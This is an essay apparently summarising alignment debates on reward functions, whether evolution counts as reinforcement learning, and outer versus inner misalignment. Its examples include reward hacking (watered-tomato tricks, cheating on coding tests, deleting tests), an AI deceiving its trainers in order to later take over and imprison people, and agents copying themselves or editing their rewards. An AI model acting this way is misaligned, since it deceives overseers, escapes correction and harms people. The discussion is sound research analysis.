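A comment under *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* distinguishes a system that maximizes something similar to its reward function from one that maximizes the number its reward module sends it. Gwern gives good reason to think AlphaZero does the first, at least approximately, but he doesn't show that it would do the second if it could.

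### Is a reward a statement of aims?

Byrnes and Cannell disagreed about whether a reward captures the designer's aim exactly or only roughly. If Turner is right, both may have started from a mistake. He argues that designers should think of a reward as a schedule for strengthening useful habits, not as a statement of how good outcomes are. For example, a dog trainer gives a treat to strengthen the habit of sitting, without believing that sitting is what makes a dog's life good.

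Turner is right that people can choose rewards purely for their effect on learning, such as the penalty for thirst that helped an agent learn to eat. But any reward ranks policies, whatever the designer's reason for choosing it, and whether that ranking matches the designer's own doesn't depend on the trained system's goals. Turner's criticism therefore doesn't refute Byrnes's example.

The ranking also affects training, even with the methods Turner had in mind. In the simplest policy-gradient method, without discounting, the average change to the policy is proportional to

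E[Σ G × ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here G is the return that followed an action, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change in the network that most increases the probability of taking action a in situation s. The sum covers every action the agent took, and E is the average over many episodes. Actions that led to a high return become more likely compared with the others. This is the strengthening of habits that Turner describes. The same expression is the slope of the policy's expected return, so each small step moves the policy towards a higher return on average, as the textbooks say.

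The formula also shows why the CoinRun agent went wrong. The sum includes only situations that the agent met, and in training the coin was always at the end of the level. The reward function would have correctly scored a level with the coin elsewhere, but that had no effect on the policy.

Reward can also be a target for people even if no trained system pursues it. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* points out that researchers design RL methods to produce systems that score highly. Researchers also care about how efficient a method is and how widely it works, but they would soon abandon one that reliably produced low scores.

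Turner's argument does weaken the inference that a system's goal is whatever it was rewarded for. After training with an exact reward for right answers, some of Mishra and colleagues' models chose A. Similarly, a designer who trains on a proxy can't assume that the system will pursue that proxy, because it may have learned something else that correlated with both the proxy and her objective during training.

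## What the choice of definition changes in alignment analysis

The argument between Byrnes and Cannell began with human evolution, and Cannell wanted a definition of reinforcement learning that would settle whether natural selection is a case of it. If it is, people are an example of RL favouring one thing, the spread of genes, and producing creatures who mostly want other things. Cannell's definition excludes this example because it requires a proxy reward, which natural selection lacks. But most of what researchers conclude about AI from human evolution, and most ways of classifying AI failures, don't depend on whether natural selection counts as RL.

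### Is natural selection reinforcement learning?

In the comments under *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Byrnes applied Russell and Norvig's broad definition of RL to evolution. In his account, the reward is inclusive genetic fitness, and the policy is a genome that grows into a brain and body in the right environment. Exploration happens through random mutations, each of which starts in a few organisms and spreads through the species only if it helps them reproduce.

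Cannell said earlier in the thread that he had never seen researchers who work on evolutionary algorithms classify them as RL. These algorithms test many candidates in parallel and use each candidate's score to decide how many copies of it to make. He described RL as nearly always a gradient method, which calculates how to adjust each number in a network. An evolutionary algorithm can't identify which part of a candidate made it successful, so it works poorly when there are many numbers to set.

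*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) describes evolutionary methods as ways of solving RL problems. Such a method runs many fixed policies, keeps the ones that collect the most reward, and tries random variations of them in the next round. Sutton and Barto leave these methods out of their book to focus on agents that learn while interacting with their environment. They also doubt that evolutionary methods are especially well suited to RL problems on their own. Since they define an RL method as one that is well suited to such problems, evolution is at best a marginal case of RL.

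Noughts and crosses illustrates their reservation. Suppose an evolutionary method plays one policy for 1,000 games and records only how many it won. If the policy does well, the method keeps all of it, including its replies to positions that never came up. A method that learns during play would adjust its estimates for the positions it met. *Evolutionary Algorithms*, part of an AI textbook's chapter on RL, points out how much smaller this can make the search. With 20 situations and two actions in each, there are only 40 situation-action pairs to assess, but 2²⁰, or about a million, complete policies.

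The two kinds of method can be hard to distinguish. An evolution strategy adds random noise to a neural network's weights, runs each altered copy, and moves the weights towards the alterations that earned a higher return. For example, if a network's only weight is 0.5, and a weight of 0.6 earns 12 while a weight of 0.4 earns 8, the estimated slope of the return is (12 − 8)/0.2 = 20, so the method raises the weight. Policy-gradient methods also follow an estimated slope, but they estimate it by varying the agent's actions. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports results on Atari games and simulated robots, which are standard RL tasks, although its title contrasts the method with RL. The title makes sense if "reinforcement learning" means a family of methods rather than a kind of problem.

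None of these classifications depends on whether the reward is a proxy. Cannell could have made a better case that natural selection is not RL by arguing that it has no reward at all, exact or otherwise. A program that imitates evolution computes a score for each candidate, but nothing in nature computes an organism's fitness and sends it to a learning algorithm. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that natural selection applies only a minimal criterion, survival past reproductive age, and doesn't move towards a known objective as a gradient method does.

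Anyone who treats fitness as a reward has to decide how to measure it. TekhneMakre, Cannell's critic, imagined a gene whose carriers reproduce slightly more than others, while every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Suppose that, in a species that reproduces without sex, non-carriers leave 1 − 0.1q surviving offspring on average, where q is the share of carriers. Carriers leave 2% more, so the gene spreads to the whole species. The average is then 0.918, and the population shrinks by about 8% in each generation. The gene is a complete success if the reward is its share of the gene pool, but not if the reward is the number of copies. Cannell replied that selection also acts on larger groups and would eventually work against such a gene. TekhneMakre thought that nearly all selection happens within the gene pool.

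### What human evolution can tell us about AI

To make the disagreement more specific, Byrnes set out four claims about a learning algorithm whose reward function is X:

1. The trained system will not necessarily want X explicitly.
2. The trained system cannot possibly want X explicitly.
3. If nobody makes a particular effort to align the system, the probability that it catastrophically fails to achieve X at all is some number, which the reader has to fill in.
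4. If the trained system ends up wanting Y, which differs from X but is closely related to it, the system will end up achieving a lot of X.

Byrnes expected everyone to agree that most people don't explicitly want to maximize their inclusive genetic fitness, and to reject the claim that nobody does, since someone almost certainly does. Most people have never heard of inclusive genetic fitness, and most who know that donating sperm or eggs would raise theirs still don't donate. Cannell disputed the first claim. He thought that an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin did want reproductive fitness, unless wanting it "explicitly" requires having in mind the term, which biologists coined in 1964.

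If natural selection isn't RL, there is one less piece of evidence for the first claim, but others remain. CoinRun is an undisputed case of RL, and its agent ran past the coin. Byrnes notes that some people dismiss that result because the agent wasn't clever enough to understand its reward. An example from the brain addresses their objection without relying on evolution. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes describes people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though the brain's reward system would reward them for taking it. An opioid addict may even effectively edit that reward system by taking naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects. Cannell regards learning in the brain as RL, so his definition doesn't exclude this example.

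Evolution might have been most informative about the third claim. Byrnes understood Soares to put its probability at perhaps 90% or more. Byrnes declined to give a general figure, but guessed about 50% for the algorithms he expects people to use for AGI. He didn't base this guess on evolution, which makes one small update every 20 years or so, while a typical training run makes one every second or faster.

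Byrnes prefers a different comparison, set out in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, in which the human genome corresponds to the training code, a person's lifetime of learning to the training run, and an adult's behaviour to the trained program. Evolution corresponds at most to an outer search over a few of the code's settings. In the thread, he said that natural selection would be a poor guide to AI training even if it were RL by definition, because it works so differently. Cannell's own analogy was between genetic evolution, which produces brains, and technological evolution, which produces AI systems. How useful that comparison is also depends on how the two processes work, not on which of them is RL.

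They also disagreed about whether humans have failed by evolution's standard. Byrnes pointed out that the same history fits many possible rewards. A reward might count only copies of genes in physical DNA, include copies in accurate simulations, or accept any format that does the same job. If people someday upload their minds to computers, the outcome could score zero on the first measure and very high on another. Cannell replied that humans have done extremely well so far by any reasonable measure, and that predictions about uploading aren't evidence.

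Cannell also set a low bar for success, which was avoiding extinction or something close to it. Another participant guessed that the future would contain about 1% of what evolution could have achieved at best, and called that a failure. Cannell wouldn't, because the world's richest person hasn't failed at being rich by having $100 billion, even if the maximum might be $100 trillion. Most of us would want much more from AI than Cannell requires of evolution.

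The fourth claim concerns proxies most directly. The Sumerian's love for his family is a Y about as close to genetic fitness as one could hope for. Cannell seemed to find this reassuring, but Byrnes thought that whether it was depended on X, Y and the learning algorithm. He was concerned that the more a system can change the world, the more situations it can create in which X and Y diverge. This concern applies as much to a goal learned under an exact reward as to one learned under a proxy.

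Byrnes later made much the same argument without relying on evolution. He imagined Ev, a demigod who designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high genetic fitness. She gave them a learning algorithm and a set of drives, such as a taste for sweet food, and tested the design in Africa at the time. When she returns today, she finds people eating ice cream and taking contraceptives. Some dislike the appetite she gave them and take Ozempic to suppress it.

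Ev's humans are RL learners under either definition, and their reward is a proxy that a designer wrote, which is the case Cannell had in mind. In Byrnes's account, Cannell and the researcher Katja Grace would say that Ev should be pleased because people are numerous and still have children. Byrnes answers that Ev is fictional, so one can give her any goal that would have led to the same design, and that what matters is how surprised she would be. He acknowledges that the analogy is weaker in another respect, because Ev left her creations alone for 100,000 years, while AI developers can test their systems, inspect them and supervise them as they run.

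The label matters to one argument in the thread. Byrnes first raised evolution as a counterexample to the belief that misalignment in RL is impossible, which works only if evolution counts as RL. CoinRun can serve as the counterexample instead. Believing that every reward is a proxy carries a greater risk, because it may lead someone to blame every failure on the gap between the reward and the objective. In CoinRun, they would rewrite a reward rule that was already correct, when moving the coin in a few training levels would have helped.

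### Ways of sorting failures

Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) to discuss training that produces a mesa-optimizer, a system that searches for plans that do well by its own objective. Outer alignment is about whether the base objective, the quantity that training improves, matches the programmers' intentions, and inner alignment is about whether the mesa-optimizer's objective matches the base objective. The base objective need not be a reward, so the terms apply to supervised learning too. It can also match the programmers' intentions perfectly, which leaves only the inner problem.

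A gap such as the one between genetic fitness and the human taste for sugar can be an inner or an outer failure, depending on what counts as the training process. If natural selection is the training process and fitness its objective, people who want sugar for its own sake have a different goal from the one that training favoured, which is an inner failure. In the story of Ev, the taste for sugar is part of a reward function that she wrote, and it differs from what she wanted, which is an outer failure. So if a definition of RL changes which process we regard as the learner, it can change the name of the failure even though the people and the ice cream are the same.

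*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) uses another division in its small simulated environments for testing RL agents. In each environment, the agent learns from a reward function, and the researchers also score it with a performance function that represents what they wanted and that the agent never sees. The two functions differ in specification problems. In one, an agent that should water tomatoes earns a reward for each tomato that looks watered, and it can step onto a square that makes them all look watered. In another, the agent receives a penalty for taking a forbidden shortcut only when a supervisor is present, although the researchers disapprove of the shortcut either way.

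In robustness problems, the two functions agree, but scoring well on them is hard. In one environment, an agent learns to reach a goal without falling into lava, and the researchers then test it with the edge of the lava moved. Leike and colleagues ran ordinary RL algorithms on both groups of problems. If RL required a proxy, the same algorithm would be doing RL when it learned to water tomatoes but not when it learned to avoid lava.

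Robustness problems include more than inner misalignment. KataGo's loss of its ring-shaped groups is a robustness failure, but it is neither outer nor inner misalignment. A designer who used only those two categories might look for a bad reward or a wrong goal when the program had evaluated the position incorrectly.

### Objections to "outer" and "inner"

Rohin Shah, who led the study of the agent that followed its partner to the wrong spheres, thinks it is a mistake to sort failures into outer and inner misalignment. In *Pop quiz*, he describes an AI that writes changes to programs and earns a reward when human programmers accept them. The programmers judge every change correctly during training. Once in use, the AI imprisons people and makes them accept useless changes all day. Shah described this case to more than ten full-time alignment researchers, and most called it outer misalignment.

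He then added that the AI had known it was in training and had written useful changes to trick the programmers, because it already planned to take over the world. Almost everyone called this inner misalignment. But the second story only adds information to the first, so if the second is clearly an inner failure, the first can't clearly be an outer one.

Shah attributes part of the difficulty to situations for which nobody gave a reward. If the training objective was the quality of a change as a programmer judges it, the prisoners' approval shouldn't count and the failure is inner. If the objective was the act of accepting a change, the AI gets exactly what the objective favours and the failure is outer. Both objectives give the same rewards throughout training. CoinRun doesn't have this problem, because anyone can read its code to see what reward it would give in a new level.

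The distinction between exact and proxy rewards has the same weakness. One can judge a reward function over every situation the designer cares about only if it is clear what the function would return in each. When humans give the reward, someone has to decide whether "the reward" includes a click that the AI obtained by force. A commenter under Shah's post also objected that a reward nobody gave in training can't have influenced the system, so it makes no sense to classify the system's failures by it. This is a good reason not to treat the hypothetical reward as a cause, but that reward can still matter to a developer who plans to continue training in the new situations.

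One alternative is to look only at the feedback the system received. The failure is outer if some of that feedback was bad, and inner if all of it was good but the system still behaved badly in new situations. The classification then depends on what counts as good feedback. If feedback is good as long as it rewards only good changes, both of Shah's stories are inner failures. If those changes must also be made for good reasons, the second story is an outer failure, because the programmers rewarded an AI that was deceiving them.

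*Outer vs inner misalignment* proposes sorting failures by whether the main cause was incorrect rewards in training or inductive biases, the factors that lead a system to generalize in one way and not another. Shah considers this an improvement, but says there is often no single root cause. Suppose programmers wrongly accept 30 out of 10,000 changes, and the AI later cheats. The 30 mistakes may have taught it to cheat or made no difference, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

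Another commenter defended the split between outer and inner failures for rewards that depend only on outward behaviour. He proposed testing whether anyone can point to a moment in training when the AI did something its programmers didn't want and was rewarded for it. Nobody can in either of Shah's stories, so both are inner failures by this test. The test is clear and easy to apply but, as Shah replied, it leaves open how many such moments make a failure outer. Shah would use "outer" and "inner" only for steps in a plan, if at all, and would instead ask about the quality of the feedback, the range of the training data, and what the AI knows that its overseers don't.

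Byrnes finds the terms useful for agents that use a learned estimate of future reward to choose between plans. For him, an outer failure occurs when the reward function rewards something the programmer didn't want, and an inner failure occurs when the learned estimate is wrong about a new plan. The reward function can correct the estimate afterwards, but that is too late if the plan was to copy the agent onto other computers or edit the reward. Unlike Hubinger and colleagues, Byrnes doesn't require the system to have a different objective of its own for a failure to count as inner, so his definition would also cover KataGo's mistaken forecasts.

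Turner objects to the strategy behind inner and outer alignment. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he describes it as a plan to write an objective that captures what people want almost perfectly, then train an AI on it so that the AI cares about nothing else. He thinks both steps are unnecessary and perhaps harder than alignment itself. Suppose the designer wants diamonds and trains an AI to seek plans that an expert would rate as producing many diamonds. If the second step works, the AI wants high ratings, so it has a reason to look for plans that fool the expert. Turner is 95% confident that any such rating method would have errors for the AI to find, and he would rather train an AI that wants diamonds.

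Some of this applies less to chess, where a correct check for checkmate has no errors that a program can find by making legal moves. Turner's expert is therefore a poor model of AlphaZero's reward. He allows that the two terms have some uses, and his examples of failed objectives come from outside games. His main point is still a useful corrective. An exact reward isn't enough for alignment, as CoinRun shows, and it may not be necessary if a designer can find an imperfect reward that reliably teaches a system the right values. Turner offers human values as the only known example of something like this. But those values also include cruelty and greed, so the example shows only that an imperfect reward can sometimes work.

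### Four cases compared

The table applies the two definitions to an undisputed example of RL, a common way of training chatbots, and the two cases that Cannell wanted to separate.

| Learner | RL on Russell and Norvig's wording? | RL if the reward must be a proxy? | Where a mismatch could lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Yes | No, if the aim is to win by its training rules | Between winning and the moves or forecasts it has learned |
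| Language model trained on human ratings | Yes | Yes, if the developer wants more than high ratings | Between the ratings and the developer's aim, or between the ratings and what the model has learned |
| Brain learning during a lifetime | Yes, if its drives count as rewards | Yes, if the drives stand in for fitness | Between fitness and the drives, or between the drives and what the person comes to value |
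| Natural selection | Yes, if fitness counts as a reward | No | Between fitness and what organisms want or do |

The brain is a less certain example of RL than Byrnes and Cannell's exchange suggests. In a comment under *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes says that neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does RL, mainly because they differ over how broadly to define the term. The brain does RL if the term covers anything that obeys Thorndike's law of effect, the rule that animals repeat actions that had satisfying results, but not if it covers only the algorithms that AI researchers now publish under that name. Psychologists were using the term "reinforcement learning" before AI researchers adopted it.

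The two definitions classify AlphaZero and natural selection differently, but the last column is the same under both. A developer who checked only whether a system counted as RL under Cannell's definition would learn, if it did, that its reward was a proxy, but not how the proxy differed from her aim. She would also get no warning about a system such as AlphaZero, whose failures have other causes.

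### How far the optimizer can roam

The writer porby thought the label "RL" explained little about MuZero and preferred to ask how far an optimizer can depart from its designers' intentions. His reason was that if an agent is rarely rewarded and has no other guidance, no practical amount of computation is likely to find a policy that earns the reward. Successful training must therefore get guidance from somewhere, such as the structure of a game, extra rewards for progress, or a model that already contains a lot of knowledge. He argued that this guidance also makes the result easier to predict.

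On this view, a future system that used a strong language model to guide its exploration might surpass people at open-ended tasks and still behave fairly predictably. Byrnes offered human civilization as a counterexample. He said that people learn with a lot of built-in guidance, but nobody could have inferred from the structure of the human brain that a civilization would invent nuclear weapons.

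The reward hacking experiments partly support Byrnes. Golechha and colleagues' models had already learned from large amounts of human text, but they often learned to cheat on programming tests even when the prompt asked them not to. Their knowledge of human behaviour narrowed the search but also made certain ways of cheating easy to find.

Room to explore strategies differs from room to act, though porby's phrase combines them. AlphaZero can explore a vast number of strategies but can act only by choosing legal moves. A coding agent might explore much less and still be able to delete the tests. Each new action adds policies that the reward has to rank correctly, so room to act directly affects whether the reward is exact. For example, the cleaning robot's sensor was good enough until the robot could lift the rug.

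### The case for research on reward design

Byrnes accepts that AlphaZero's reward was easy to write, but thinks the reward for a very capable general agent will be hard to get right. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he points out that a reward function is a tiny part of a program but has a huge effect on its behaviour. If the programmers had swapped the rewards for winning and losing, AlphaZero would have become superhuman at losing. In Othello, learning to lose amounts to mastering a different game. He complains that a 300-page RL textbook typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximize it.

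His example of the difficulty is a penalty for lying, which in practice is a penalty for getting caught lying, because the reward function can penalize only the lies it detects. Suppose a lie adds 10 to an agent's reward and detection subtracts 50. If the probability of getting caught is p, the lie changes the expected reward by 10 − 50p, so training will favour any lie with less than a 20% chance of detection. A larger penalty lowers that threshold but never brings it to zero, and it gives the agent more reason to learn to lie well.

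Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. He thinks nearly all rewards in the RL literature are behaviorist, and that they would eventually teach a powerful agent to pretend to cooperate. People also get rewards from their thoughts, such as the pleasure of realizing that a confusing remark an hour ago was a compliment. He thinks the drives behind human morality and self-image work this way, and he wants neuroscientists to find out how, so that AI researchers might borrow the mechanism. He describes his own account of those drives as hypotheses that need much more experimental data. A reward that depends on an AI's thoughts would also need a reliable way to read them, or the AI might learn to think in ways that would be misread.

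Part of his case rests on a forecast that AI developers will move from language models back towards RL agents that learn more as people do. He supports this by comparing the little instruction a person needs to learn to drive with the 15 years and $5 billion engineers have spent teaching computers to do it. Commenters replied that learner drivers already have years of experience of the world, and that people have spent a century designing roads and cars to suit human drivers. Rewards would be worth studying even if the forecast were wrong because, as another commenter pointed out, RL already plays a growing part in training language models, and researchers have done little to compare how different rewards affect the models' alignment.

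Turner and Byrnes are closer on this point than their views of "outer" and "inner" suggest. Byrnes is looking for a reward that would lead an AI to care about people's welfare for its own sake, and such a reward need not measure welfare exactly. It might work more like the thirst penalty in Singh and colleagues' experiment, which was a poor measure of eating but still taught the agent to find food. Byrnes allows that perhaps no reward function would make a powerful AI care in this way, and he thinks that would be worth knowing too.
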